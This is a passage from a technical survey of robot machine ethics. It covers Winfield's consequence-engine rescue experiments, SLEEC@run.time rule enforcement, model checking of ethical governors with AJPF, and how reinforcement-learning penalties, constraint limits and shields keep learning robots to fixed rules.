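This gives the person's safety strict priority. The robot would accept its own destruction to reduce the person's score from 4 to 3. But if the person scored 10 whatever the robot did, the robot would protect itself. Winfield and colleagues note the resemblance to Asimov's First Law but do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

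### The hole experiments

The experiments used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for the human. The arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres, and the hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Robot H could not detect it and drove straight ahead except to avoid obstacles. A motion-tracking system gave robot A the positions of everything in the arena, and a laptop ran the simulations because the robot's own computer was too weak.

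The engine ran every half second. Its simulator worked about 600 times faster than real time, which gave it 300 seconds of simulated time per cycle. The researchers chose to look ten seconds ahead, so the engine could test about 30 actions:

0.5 s × 600 = 300 s = 30 actions × 10 s

Each action was a move to one of 30 points on a grid around the hole and robot A's goal. One scoring function favoured points near the goal. When the simulation showed robot H in danger, a stronger function favoured points that brought robot A closer to robot H. The engine also penalised moves that would take robot A into the hole.

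When robot A was alone, it went round the hole every time. When robot H was heading for the hole, robot A rescued it in every run. Robot A left its route and drove into robot H's path, triggering robot H's obstacle avoidance, which turned robot H away. Robot A then continued to its goal.

The researchers then added another robot, H2, so that two stand-ins for humans approached the hole at the same time from equal distances. They ran this trial 33 times. Winfield and colleagues report that robot A saved at least one of the two in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), an article by Winfield, gives the counts behind those percentages:

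- Robot A saved one robot in 16 runs.
- It saved both in 3 runs.
- It saved neither in 14 runs, or 42%.

Robot A usually had enough time to save one of them. In videos of the failed runs, it started towards one robot, then turned towards the other and lost too much time, which Winfield calls dithering. The rule gave it no reason to prefer either robot. The engine also started afresh every half second, with no memory of the rescue it had just begun, so a small change in the scores could send the robot the other way.

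Starting afresh helped when only one robot was in danger. The engine assumed that robot H would keep moving in a straight line at a constant speed, which was never quite true, but frequent updates corrected the error as robot A came closer. But the same lack of memory probably made the dithering worse.

Most of the successes were due to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place or time, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first, and robot A set off early enough to save it. In three runs, robot A also reached the other in time.

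Winfield and colleagues decided against adding a rule for choosing between H and H2, arguing that such a choice should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to have engineers alone decide whether a robot should save a child before an adult. The argument is less convincing for two identical robots, where picking one at random and sticking with it would probably have saved more of them. Without the rule, robot A saved neither in 14 runs.

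The experiments show that a real robot can predict and prevent harm quickly enough in a very simple world. But robot A already had a map of the arena and could not have responded to a new hazard. The rescues also worked only because robot H swerved automatically, which a distracted person might not do.

### Running the written rules

Arkin and Winfield each wrote rules for a particular task. SLEEC@run.time, which De Sanctis and colleagues presented in April 2026, can run any set of rules written in the "when, then, unless" form. Engineers translate the rules into an abstract state machine, a mathematical model that a computer can execute. They can check this model before deployment and then run the same model alongside the robot, which leaves fewer chances for translation errors. They can also upload a revised model without rewriting the robot's controller.

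The system has three main components. The monitor turns sensor data into the conditions the rules mention. The enforcer runs the model and works out the robot's obligations. The executor converts those obligations into tasks and sends them to the robot's own planning software.

Under one rule, if a patient asks the rehabilitation robot for food outside mealtime, the robot must explain why she cannot eat yet. If her glucose is low, it must instead give her a snack that her diet allows and tell the nurse.

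Suppose a patient asks for a biscuit at three in the afternoon, outside the 12:30 to 1:00 mealtime. The robot's speech recognition picks up the request, its clock supplies the time and the patient's smartwatch sends her glucose reading. From these the monitor derives three true-or-false values: a (she has asked for food), m (it is mealtime) and g (her glucose is low). Somebody has to set the threshold for low glucose, just as De Sanctis and colleagues decided that a room is too warm at 26 °C.

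A change in these values prompts the enforcer to run the model, which applies two formulas:

- a ∧ ¬m ∧ ¬g → explain
- a ∧ ¬m ∧ g → give snack ∧ inform nurse

If her glucose is normal, the executor instructs the planning software to have the robot speak the explanation. If it is low, the executor requests the snack and the message to the nurse. These tasks take precedence over whatever the robot had planned, but the robot may not start them at once because it must first reach a state where it can safely switch tasks.

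The researchers list the principles that each rule upholds or compromises. They record that the refusal protects the patient's health but somewhat compromises her dignity and autonomy. Anyone who reviews the rules can then see the trade-off, although the record does not show that it is right.

De Sanctis and colleagues call the system's state "ethics-respectful" when no rule requires the robot to act, provided that the rule set is complete. The enforcer cannot check for completeness, so if the designers forgot a rule, it cannot distinguish a state where that rule was needed from one where nothing is wrong. For example, the food rule applies only when the patient asks, so it would not stop the robot's own controller from offering her a biscuit in mid-afternoon.

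### Testing the enforcement

To test the system, the researchers generated 750 cases, each pairing random values for the conditions in the rules with the obligations that should follow. A small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot 4, replaced the care robot. Software supplied the conditions directly and simulated the robot's actions, so the test involved no real speech recognition, glucose readings or snacks.

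The enforced obligation matched the expected one in all 750 cases. If the cases were independent, this result would put the error rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, but only for cases generated the same way.

The robot received each new obligation an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the change in conditions that triggered it, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. Running the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds on average. Most of the delay came from the software around the model. The measurement leaves out the time a real robot would need to recognise speech or carry out the task.

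The model's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses in the rule set, so doubling the clauses made it take about four times as long. The researchers measured this in 5,500 further tests on 110 artificial sets they generated, with 10 to 60 rules each. The slowdown should not matter much at present. The largest published set they considered has 39 rules for a car, and the model took 15 milliseconds on a set of about that size.

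The 750 matches show that the program applies the rules as its designers interpreted them, but they cannot show that this interpretation is right, because the expected answers relied on it too. According to the project's website, GSSI's *SLEEC@run.time*, the last true defeater takes precedence. But the code on the same page uses the nested reading, in which a later defeater counts only when all the earlier ones are true. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) also uses this nested reading to encode the firefighting drone's rule.

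The difference could affect a patient. One rule has the robot remind a patient to eat if the patient is not ready for a meal. Its defeaters cover, in order, a patient who is asleep, one in the dreaming stage of sleep, and one at risk of dangerously low blood sugar. In the last case, the robot must alert the nurse. But in the code, the last defeater applies only if the patient is also asleep and dreaming. If the patient is awake and at risk, the robot gives a reminder to eat but does not alert the nurse under this rule. A test whose expected result was only the reminder would pass.

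De Sanctis and colleagues discuss a similar order in an exercise rule, where the robot considers physical problems only after encouraging the patient to continue. They defend this order as a way to avoid needless interruptions, and say that the robot's ordinary control program should handle severe problems. The robot's safety therefore depends partly on software that the enforcement tests did not cover.

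The researchers also ran the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot. ARI displayed exercises and, when the rule required it, asked the user how to proceed. The test shows that the system can direct a real humanoid, but it involved only one rule. The ARI version also does not yet implement time limits, so it could not, for example, enforce the requirement to alert a nurse if the robot fails to wake a patient within five minutes.

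### Asking experts about the rules

The 750 cases were a form of verification. For validation, the researchers interviewed four academics about whether the rules were clear, complete and correct, and whether they fit the scenario's ethical concerns. They chose people who were easy to reach, a method called convenience sampling. All four worked in areas related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods.

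Their comments improved the rules. One expert suggested a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness during exercise, and another refined it. In a third version of the rule about closing the door for privacy, the robot asks the patient's preference if the room is too warm. The experts disagreed about why the robot should not share a patient's data without her consent. Two saw this as respect for her autonomy, while one considered it a legal requirement. The researchers treated it as a legal requirement.

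The interviews are useful evidence that specialists could understand the rules and find gaps in them. They provide little evidence that the rules suit a rehabilitation centre, because the researchers did not interview patients, nurses or diabetes specialists. A patient who is refused food might object for reasons that would not occur to an expert in formal logic.

### When no good action remains

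Arkin's governor, Winfield's consequence engine and SLEEC@run.time need different information and fail in different ways.

| | Arkin's governor | Consequence engine | SLEEC@run.time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A proposed lethal action | About 30 possible moves | Current conditions |
| If no acceptable action remains | Holds fire | Chooses the least harmful move, but may dither if two rescues score equally | Uses a fallback if the rule has one |
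| Speed | Repeats its checks whenever the controller proposes an action | Updates every 0.5 seconds | Mean delay of 76.1 milliseconds, without real sensing |
| What it must predict | Damage from each weapon and release position | Movements over the next 10 seconds | Nothing while running |

Arkin's governor can always find a permitted action because its rules assume that not firing is acceptable. A prohibition overrides even an obligation to attack. Arkin and colleagues believe their design would also suit homes and hospitals, but doing nothing is much less safe there. A care robot that did nothing in every doubtful case would leave an unconscious person on the floor.

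The consequence engine avoids this problem by comparing actions, including standing still, instead of forbidding them. It can choose a collision if every other action is worse. The drawback is that it rules nothing out absolutely. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a person is about to fall, the robot may bump into someone who was never in danger.

SLEEC@run.time can enforce a duty to help as well as a ban, because it specifies what the robot must do. But the robot must be able to carry out the duty. If the snack cupboard is empty, the food rule provides no alternative. De Sanctis and colleagues place a robot that fails to fulfil its obligations in an "ethics-disregarding" region, from which, by their definition, it cannot return to an ethical state. They also rely on designers to remove conflicts in advance, for example by checking that the model never requires the robot to open and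 close a door at once.

### Speed and prediction

SLEEC@run.time's delay is less than a sixth of the consequence engine's half-second cycle. The figures come from different computers and tasks, but SLEEC@run.time is also faster because it evaluates formulas, whereas the engine has to simulate the future. The engine can simulate 300 seconds per cycle, so looking 20 seconds ahead instead of ten would cut the number of actions it could test from 30 to 15. Half a second was fast enough for e-pucks, which move a few centimetres in that time, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about seven metres.

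Arkin's governor also has to predict, but only the effects of weapons on a known area, and only when the controller proposes an attack. The consequence engine needs a model of how people will move, which is much harder to get right outside an arena with two simple robots.

SLEEC@run.time avoids prediction while the robot runs because the people who wrote the rules made the predictions beforehand. They judged that a snack would help a patient with low glucose and that other patients could wait. This makes the robot fast and its behaviour easier to inspect, but the robot can miss harm that is still developing. If a patient's glucose is falling quickly but is still above the cut-off when she asks for food, the rule requires the robot to explain why she cannot eat.

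## How can compliance be proved before deployment?

The 750 tests of SLEEC@run.time used a random sample of the situations its rules covered, whereas model checking covers them all. Engineers give a model checker a program and a property, and the checker runs the program on every combination of inputs it could receive. If the property always holds, they have a proof about the program before the robot leaves the laboratory. Otherwise, the checker returns a counterexample, a run that breaks the property.

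The method suits a rational agent, a decision program built from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. In a sample rule from *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013), if the program has the goal of eating and believes it has money but no food, it adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats. Engineers can find out both what the program chose and why, because the rule states its conditions in a readable form that neural networks lack.

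### Running the program on every input

Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, explains the search with a robot that has two rules. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows a path if it believes there is one. The property to prove is

□(B obstacle → stop)

The symbol □ means "always" and B means "the robot believes". Each of the two beliefs can be true or false, so the checker must try four cases. Suppose the program uses the first rule in its list that applies, as programs in many of these languages do.

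| Obstacle? | Path? | Obstacle rule listed first | Path rule listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| No | Yes | Follows path | Follows path |
| Yes | No | Stops | Stops |
| Yes | Yes | Stops | Follows path |

The last row is a counterexample for the program that lists the path rule first. An engineer who tested obstacles and paths separately would have missed it.

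A real decision program repeats a cycle of updating its beliefs, choosing a rule and acting, so the checker must search sequences of inputs. Whenever the program requests information, the checker supplies one possible answer and lets it continue. When the run ends, or reaches a state the checker has already examined, the checker returns to the last request and supplies a different answer. It finishes when it has no answers left to try.

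Most of the proofs described here use MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages), a free toolkit. It builds on Java PathFinder, which runs Java programs on a modified virtual machine that can go back and take another branch. MCAPL's Agent Infrastructure Layer helps engineers build interpreters for agent languages such as Gwendolen. Its model checker, AJPF, lets engineers state properties about a program's beliefs and goals.

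AJPF can check a Gwendolen program directly. Many other model checkers need a separate model of the program, which may differ from the program itself. But running the real program takes more time and memory, so AJPF can search fewer states.

### Why engineers check only the decision program

An uncrewed aircraft typically has a decision program that chooses where to go and an autopilot that flies it there. Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose testing the hardware in real conditions, analysing the autopilot mathematically and in simulation, and using model checking for the decision program.

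The autopilot deals with speeds and angles that vary continuously, so it has far too many states to search one by one. The decision program usually receives only true-or-false signals, such as "fuel low", that show whether a reading has crossed some threshold, rather than the exact reading.

The resulting proof covers the robot's choices but not their effects. In Fisher's (2015) summary, engineers verify what the system tries to do and why.

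Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend this limit by arguing that no model of the real world can be exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. They also compare the program to a person, since we regard people as behaving safely if they competently choose the safest option on the information they have. A proof about choices therefore lets investigators distinguish a robot that knowingly chose a dangerous option from one that had false beliefs.

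The comparison is fair but incomplete, because people also blame a driver who did not look. An aircraft with a poor camera passes the same proof as one with a good camera, so engineers need separate evidence about its sensors.

### An aircraft that has to land

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft with an ethical policy. An ethical policy is a set of principles ranked by how grave it is to break each one, with ties allowed. The aircraft's policy has four principles, starting with the gravest to break:

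1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage the aircraft itself.
4. Do not damage property.

Dennis and Fisher describe one of the test scenarios, an emergency landing with four possible sites.

| Landing site | What the landing puts at risk |
|---|---|
| Empty field | Nothing |
| Field with overhead power lines | Property |
| Empty public road | Property |
| Field with people in it | People |

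The model checker varied which sites were available. The researchers checked, for example, that the aircraft landed on the road only if it had no empty field to land in.

Each of the four sites can be available or unavailable, which gives 16 combinations. The policy selects the empty field in the eight that include it, and the road or the power-line field in six others. In one combination, the aircraft lands among people because no other site is available. In the remaining one, no site is available at all.

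Dennis and Fisher treat this as a check on the policy more than on the program, because the researchers had already decided which landing was right in each case and wanted to know whether their ranking would lead to that landing.

The policy does not settle whether the road is better than the power-line field, since both landings put only property at risk. In an earlier version of the work, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used a longer list of concerns and gave each a number, with higher numbers for graver breaches. The empty field is not available in that version.

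| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |

The aircraft first compares the gravest breach in each plan and prefers the plan whose gravest breach has the lower rank. If the ranks are equal, it prefers the plan with fewer breaches at that rank. If the counts are also equal, it compares the counts at the next rank down. Landing among people is therefore the worst choice. The other two sites each have one breach of rank 4, but the power-line field also has one of rank 3, so the aircraft chooses the road.

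The program checks only whether a plan breaks a concern, not how badly. A field with one person at its far edge counts the same as a crowded one, and the aircraft would land on any road to avoid either, however much damage that caused.

### How the aircraft gets its options

During normal flight, the aircraft follows ordinary plans without using its policy. These plans comply with the Rules of the Air, the legal code for pilots, and the researchers assume that they are ethical. If no ordinary plan applies, or the one in use isn't working, the program requests new routes from a separate planner, which labels each route with the concerns it might break.

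Arkin's governor blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition. But the aircraft's program may choose a plan that breaks a principle if every alternative is at least as bad, because an aircraft that is short of fuel has to come down somewhere.

A correct choice depends on correct labels. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the routes and labels by hand for each scenario. A planner that overlooked people in a field would lead the aircraft to land there, and the proof would still hold.

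The 2013 researchers ran their proof on a scenario with another aircraft approaching head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

- Turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right (2).
- Return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (4).
- Make an emergency landing, which breaks the low-flying rule (2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (3) and an aircraft (4).

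The aircraft turns left. If the intruder matches that turn too, the aircraft returns to base. The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail. It explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds to check each property.

The researchers proved four properties of the same form: if the chosen plan violates a given concern, every other untried plan violates one at least as grave. These properties are weaker than the aircraft's actual ranking. Suppose the left turn has failed and a faulty program chooses the emergency landing over returning to base. All four properties still hold, because returning to base also risks a collision with an aircraft, the gravest concern on the list. But the emergency landing is worse because it adds two other violations. The researchers say further properties of this kind can establish that the aircraft always takes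 the most ethical option.

A proof also takes the ranking of outcomes as given. In another of the paper's scenarios, the uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail on a runway while an aircraft with people on board crosses ahead. The text ranks a collision with that aircraft as most serious (4) and damage to the uncrewed aircraft as least serious (1), so the program turns left into the runway lights. The printed code reverses these numbers, presumably by mistake. If the program followed that code and treated higher numbers as more serious, it would continue straight into the other aircraft, and a proof that it obeyed its policy would still succeed.

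### Checking a governor that simulates outcomes

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied AJPF to Winfield's consequence engine, the governor that simulates possible actions and scores the results. They had to rebuild it in Java because AJPF could not check the original Python program. They also replaced the laboratory with a grid of 25 squares containing a robot, two simulated people and a hole in the middle.

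The researchers proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. Instead, they proved the narrower property that if the robot believed a person was in danger and believed it had a safe path to that person, the person never fell in.

The researchers then exported the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the probability of an outcome from the probabilities of the steps leading to it. The first person never fell into the hole, but the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot could detect danger only after a person had moved. By then its first move had taken it to the far corner, and the hole blocked its way to the second person.

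They also checked the engine on its own, without the grid. AJPF gave it four unnamed actions and tried every combination of four predicted outcomes for each: the person falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the person has a collision, or the robot has a collision. Each action has 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, so the four actions together have 16⁴ = 65,536. They proved that the engine chose an action predicted to make the person fall in the hole only if every other action had that predicted outcome too.

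So the engine ranked its options correctly every time, but the second person still had a 72% chance of falling. The engine compares only the actions available at each moment, and moving to the far corner seemed harmless at the time. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine cannot detect whether an action will lead to a position where all the remaining options are bad.

### A governor that follows Asimov's laws

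Rebuilding a program to check it can introduce differences between the two versions. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues reduced this risk in their 2019 paper, *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They wrote the governor with a Python library for rational agents and built software that automatically translated it into a form AJPF could check, though AJPF still examined the translation rather than the original program.

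The governor ran on a NAO, a small humanoid robot. Another NAO played a person who might walk towards a dangerous object. About once a second, the governor simulated several tasks, each of which was a place to walk to, and compared them in this order:

1. How far the task keeps the person from danger.
2. How close it brings the robot to the place a person ordered it to go.
3. How far it keeps the robot from danger.
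4. How long the robot would wait for the person, or how far it would have to walk.

The first three comparisons correspond to Asimov's laws, and the last breaks ties. If two tasks are both good enough on one of the first three measures, the governor treats them as equal and moves to the next measure. In most of the experiments, for instance, any distance of more than 1.5 metres from the dangerous object was good enough.

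In one trial with the tie-break switched off, the "person" set off towards the dangerous object and the governor compared five tasks for the robot. Two were to go to the objects in the arena, and three were to go to points where the robot could cut the person off. Three of the five would have let the person get too close to danger. Of the other two, the governor selected the one that kept the robot further from the dangerous object, although the robot still had to enter its own danger zone. The robot arrived from the side instead of in front because the simulated walking times were wrong, but the person still stopped.

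The proof compares the task the governor chooses with each alternative:

- **First Law:** The chosen task does not put the person in greater danger than the alternative would.
- **Second Law:** The chosen task leaves the robot further from its ordered destination only if the alternative puts the person in greater danger.
- **Third Law:** The chosen task puts the robot in greater danger only if the alternative is worse for the person or for the order.

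This is the precise form of the claim that the robot breaks the Third Law only when every alternative breaks a higher law. "Greater danger" depends on the thresholds the engineers set. If they had set the person's threshold at 10 centimetres instead of 1.5 metres, the proof would have been the same, but the governor would have classed almost any position as safe.

### How the number of cases grows

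For each pair of tasks, AJPF considered three possible results on each of the first three comparisons: the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal. The tie-break has two results, because the researchers assumed that no two tasks had exactly the same walking distance or waiting time. One pair of tasks therefore has

3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54

combinations of results. Every extra task has to be compared with all the others, so the total rises very quickly.

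| Tasks | Pairs to compare | Combinations of results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 54 |
| 3 | 3 | 157,464 |
| 4 | 6 | About 25 billion |
| 5 | 10 | About 210,000 trillion |

These figures double if the checker also varies whether the robot believes the person is close to danger, since that belief determines which tie-break the robot uses. A model has more states than combinations because each run passes through several states.

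With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and AJPF proved each law in less than a minute. With three tasks, the researchers stopped the search after a week.

The researchers used AJPF to try to prove that the governor would always eventually choose a task. The proof quickly failed, and a counterexample helped to explain why. AJPF was supplying results that could be circular, with task 1 better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. No task was then the best, so the governor chose none.

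The researchers excluded circular results and tried again. AJPF proved compliance with all three laws, but each proof took 64 to 76 hours, over 5,000 times as long as with two tasks. The model had 1,708,076 states.

The proof for three tasks therefore covers only consistent preferences. This restriction is reasonable because the governor compares measured distances and times, so its preferences cannot form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Bremner and colleagues prove this informally. They also describe a method that produces the checker's inputs and a monitor from one written list of assumptions. The monitor can detect when an assumption fails on the working robot, which means the proof no longer applies.

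The number of tasks leaves a bigger gap. Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks enough because the governor generates three interception points when a person is in danger. But in the trial described above, the governor compared those points with the two original objects, for a total of five tasks.

### Proof by deduction

Theorem proving can close that gap. It derives a property logically from statements about the program, so a single proof can cover any number of tasks. The Third Law property, for example, has a short proof.

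Suppose the governor chose task t, although task s would have kept the robot safer. One of the governor's four comparisons must have decided in favour of t. It was not the comparison of the robot's safety, which favours s, or the tie-break, which the governor uses only when two tasks are equal on everything else. So t must have been better for the person or for the order.

This argument holds for five tasks or five hundred, and it needs no search. But it covers only the governor's definition, and a programmer could have made a mistake when turning that definition into code. AJPF's three-day search instead examined a translation of the code.

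Some researchers have used theorem provers with deontic logic. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) describes how Arkoudas and colleagues put a system devised by Murakami into the theorem prover Athena.

Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues developed the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic that can express various ethical theories. Bremner and colleagues describe its use on a NAO robot that guards a prisoner of war. When the prisoner attacks, the robot has to choose whether to hit back, which would satisfy its goal of self-defence. Bringsjord's group calls a robot "akratic", after the Greek word for weakness of will, if it acts against its own better judgement.

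Separate modules control the robot's self-defence and its handling of prisoners. Bringsjord's group argues that the software underneath both must be able to reason about ethics. It could then refuse to install a module that conflicted with the robot's duties, or overrule a goal that did. The robot would keep checking its own modules after deployment, whereas AJPF is used only before deployment.

The drawback of this approach is that people must write down, as axioms, everything a proof relies on, including what counts as an attack. If the axioms contradict each other, a prover using ordinary logic can derive any conclusion from them. For example, the firefighting drone's rules in deontic logic required it both to go home and not to go home, so a prover could use them to "prove" that the drone was perfectly safe.

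A prover may also run forever without finding a proof, and a failed attempt may not show which situation breaks the rule. A model checker always gives an example when it finds a fault. Bremner and colleagues add that many verification methods require people to translate the program by hand, and sometimes to guide the proof, whereas their own method translates it automatically.

### Recent work and the size of the systems

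*Formal Raising* (2026) describes two recent projects. Priya and Rao combine deontic logic with a logic of time and use automated theorem proving. They applied their method to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and to software that predicts loan outcomes, rather than to robots. Ghosh and Smith classify an uncrewed aircraft's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking to analyse its behaviour. Their method also covers changing surroundings and several agents acting at once.

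Other researchers calculate probabilities, which is useful when a sensor sometimes fails. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) analyses a farm robot whose perception system is not fully reliable. The researchers described the robot in RoboChart, a language for designing robot software, and used a tool called RoboTool to convert the description into a PRISM model. The model was larger than they expected, which they say is usual with automatic conversion. They recommend leaving out detail that is not needed to check the property.

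Their properties concern safety, but the same method could also be used to check the ALMI robot's fall rule. Engineers could test whether the probability that the robot calls for help in time is at least 99.9%. The answer would depend on how often the camera misses a fall, which they would have to measure in real homes.

The three-task Asimov governor, with 1.7 million states, still appears to be the largest ethical governor with a published proof that reports a state count. Bremner and colleagues used a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory and a checker that is slow by design, so 1.7 million states is not the limit of model checking in general. They suggest building a checker that works directly on Python.

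Better hardware and software would not take this kind of search much further. Counting ties, three tasks can be ranked in 13 ways on one measure, and four tasks in 75. With three measures and a strict tie-break, the number of consistent cases is

- 13³ × 6 = 13,182 for three tasks
- 75³ × 24 = 10,125,000 for four tasks

Adding a fourth task multiplies the number of cases by 768. If the proof time grew at the same rate, a 64-hour proof would take more than five years. It would be quicker to check two tasks by machine and then prove by deduction that the result holds for any number of tasks.

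## How can a robot that learns be held to fixed rules?

A model checker needs a decision program that somebody has written, but a robot that learns produces its own, which may be a neural network whose numbers nobody can interpret. Engineers can still hold such a robot to fixed rules by changing what it learns or by restricting what it can do afterwards.

In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trial and error. At each step it is in a state s, such as a position in a house, and takes an action a. It then receives a reward r(s, a), a number that the engineers define. A policy, written π, determines which action the robot takes in each state. The robot searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in expanded form is

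J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. The discount factor γ is less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

### Why a reward does not enforce a rule

Suppose a home robot earns points for delivering meals quickly and has a rule against entering a bedroom where someone is asleep. Cutting through the bedroom gains it 5 points, and the engineers deduct 3 for breaking the rule. The shortcut still gains 2 points overall, so the best policy always takes it, and more training would only make the robot break the rule more reliably.

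Engineers have four main remedies. In the table, C(π) is the expected number of violations per delivery under policy π. Someone is asleep in the bedroom during all 1,000 deliveries, and another route is always available.

| Remedy | What the robot does | Violations in 1,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Maximises J(π) − p × C(π) | 1,000 if p = 3, none if p = 6 |
| Limit on expected violations | Maximises J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ 0.01 | About 10 |
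| Shield | Chooses only actions after which it can still avoid every violation | None, if the shield's model is right |
| Supervisor using deontic logic | Chooses only actions that the rules do not forbid in the current state | None, if the facts it receives are right |

The figures for the penalty and the limit also assume that the robot has found the best policy.

### How large a penalty has to be

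In the bedroom example, any penalty above 5 points works. The threshold is harder to find when the penalty is uncertain or delayed. If the robot is penalized only when it wakes the sleeper, which happens one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 50 points. If the penalty always comes, but ten steps after the gain, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, it must exceed 5 / 0.9¹⁰, or about 14 points.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues devised a way to calculate the threshold for a whole environment. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the method, which gives the robot separate rewards for its task and for ethical conduct. A weight w then combines the two totals:

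V = V_task + w × V_ethical

The method finds the smallest w for which every best policy is also ethical, meaning that no other policy has a higher ethical total. The guarantee applies only once the robot has learned a policy close enough to the best one.

Neufeld (2022, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*) tested a similar approach on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", Pac-Man can also eat ghosts, for 200 points each. Neufeld added a rule against eating ghosts and a penalty for breaking it. Each program trained for 9,000 games on a small version with one ghost, then played 1,000 test games. The program trained only on the score ate 851 ghosts in the test games, and the one trained with the penalty ate 142.

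The 142 more likely arose because the programs had not learned accurate values for every situation than because the weight was too small. Neufeld also trained a program that needed no weight because it ranked ethical conduct strictly above the score, and it produced identical results.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies count as ethical. But when a weight combines the two totals, somebody must still choose the weight, and a very large one is not a safe default. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and every trip carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of bumping into the user. If the weighted penalty for a bump exceeds 10,000 points, the best policy is never to deliver a meal.

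### A limit on expected violations

In constrained reinforcement learning, engineers set a limit on violations and the robot learns to earn as many points as it can within that limit. Many of these methods adjust a penalty during training, raising it when violations exceed the limit and lowering it when they do not. In the bedroom example, the penalty would settle at 5 points, so the robot would gain nothing by taking the shortcut.

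The best policy under a limit of 0.01 uses the whole allowance by taking the shortcut at random in one delivery out of 100, which raises the average reward by 0.05 points. This causes about ten violations in 1,000 deliveries, and they are not accidents, because the robot could have avoided every one.

An average also doesn't show how the violations are distributed. Across 1,000 homes, a robot that broke a rule ten times in one home and never in the others would meet the same limit as one that broke it once in each of ten homes.

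Limits make sense for harms that nobody can rule out, such as rare collisions, but they suit outright bans less well. Ashton (2020), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, notes that the constraints in this research usually concern physical safety, and considers what changes when they come from the law. A law against entering someone's home forbids every entry, so a robot that entered on one visit in a hundred would still break it. Engineers could set the limit to zero, but if every policy carries some risk, no policy would meet it.

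### A shield that plans ahead

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed a filter that removes dangerous actions both during training and afterwards. Software computes the shield before the robot starts to learn:

1. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, and software converts it into a diagram that tracks whether the robot is keeping the rule.
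2. They write a rough model of what could happen after each action. It needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the real surroundings could do.
3. The software combines the two into a game. The surroundings make any move the model allows, and the robot responds with an action.
4. The software finds W, the set of positions from which the robot can avoid breaking the rule forever, whatever the surroundings do.

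While the robot runs, the shield permits an action only if it leads to a position in W. In one example, the water in a tank must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

If the valve opens at 93 litres, the level can reach 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 litres before the valve can close again. If it opens at 94, the level could reach 100, so the shield blocks opening above 93. Similarly, it blocks closing below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve reopened. The software derives these thresholds automatically from a game with 602 positions.

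Planning ahead also lets a shield enforce some duties. If a care robot must call for help within four minutes, the shield can block every action except calling just before the deadline. The shield cannot enforce a duty to call "eventually", because the robot could always call later, so there is no moment at which it has clearly broken the rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded robot never breaks the rule if the model is accurate. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some world that fits the model.

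They tested shields in simulation on robots in a grid, a car, a submarine game and the water tank. They plotted rewards and did not publish a table of violations, but the results for the car are clear. The car had to drive round a block without hitting the walls. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In one of the grids, the shielded robot reached the highest reward, but a robot trained with large penalties and no shield did not.

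### What a shield needs

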